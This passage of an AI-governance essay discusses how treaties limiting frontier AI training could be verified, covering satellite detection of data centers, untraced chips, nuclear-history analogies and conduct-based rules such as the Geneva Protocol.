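A site with about 10,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what is detectable rests on this one test, and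 that intelligence agencies may do better. They cannot rule out an undetected facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

A cluster of 3,100 H100s could have completed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run in 90 days. It would draw about 3 megawatts, which is below the level that satellites detect reliably. The strictest of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and about 320 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days. Inspectors would probably need informants, sales records or other intelligence to find a site that small.

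Sales records cover most chips but not all. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest with further work, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, there would be about 30 times as many as needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

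Governments could restrict research into better algorithms to keep the number of chips needed for a violation from falling. That would move inspection to the level of knowledge. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use. Inspectors would depend heavily on people willing to talk, because an idea doesn't require equipment they could spot, such as cooling towers.

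### Harris's line and a historian's objection

Harris adapts an idea from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences and arranges technologies by how well governments can control them. Nuclear technology is the easiest of the three to control, information technology is the hardest, and biology is in between. Her reasons include politics as well as the materials and effort a weapon requires. Governments have run nuclear programs from the start, and Hiroshima made the danger obvious. Information technology is in private hands all over the world, and most cyber weapons need no special materials or facilities.

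She also lists 27 kinds of control, from treaties to professional codes. She finds examples of 22 for nuclear technology (one of them only partial), 25 for biology and five for information technology. Biology has more than nuclear technology even though she thinks biology is harder to govern. One of the two kinds biology lacks is international oversight of what each country is doing, so a field can have many rules and still have very little inspection.

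Harris made this comparison in 2016, before anyone needed tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a model. Her description of information technology still fits a small model that runs on a gaming computer. Training a frontier model is closer to the nuclear end of her spectrum, because it needs equipment that only a few companies can make.

The University of Vienna historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the idea that nuclear technology comes with a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich writes that most nuclear proliferation crises involved disagreement about where the line was. Governments negotiated the political, legal and technical thresholds and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

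The 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium supports her, since negotiators could have picked a somewhat different number. India and its critics also disagreed about whether its 1974 explosion was peaceful. But physics limited the choices, because 4.5 percent uranium can't explode like a bomb and 90 percent uranium is suitable for a weapon, regardless of treaty definitions or what the owner declares.

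Negotiators could also agree on a threshold for AI training, but they would have less to base it on, because the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability is uncertain and falls as algorithms improve. They would have to keep revising the limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows which policies would not carry over.

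### Rules about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, governments might do better to regulate what states do than what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Nobody had to inspect a chemical plant to enforce it, because soldiers and doctors could see the effects of gas on a battlefield.

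A similar rule for AI could forbid attacks on hospitals or power grids, whichever model the attacker used. Domestic law already works this way. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had 47 members when Harris wrote, requires its members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers but does not ban the software used to do it. Governments have been less willing to restrict their own attacks. Harris notes that even those that think the laws of war apply to cyberattacks have kept the option of carrying them out.

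The victim also has to find out who was responsible, which is harder after a cyberattack than after a gas attack. Even when everyone knows who did it, the other members may not respond. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the League of Nations did not stop it. AMC Insights (2026) warns that treaties with inspectors have a similar weakness, because states tend not to demand a special inspection when a great power protects the suspect. It proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a special inspection.

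The main drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for many network intrusions, since the victim can often restore its systems, but it is much harder to accept for an engineered disease, which could keep spreading long after investigators had identified the state that released it.
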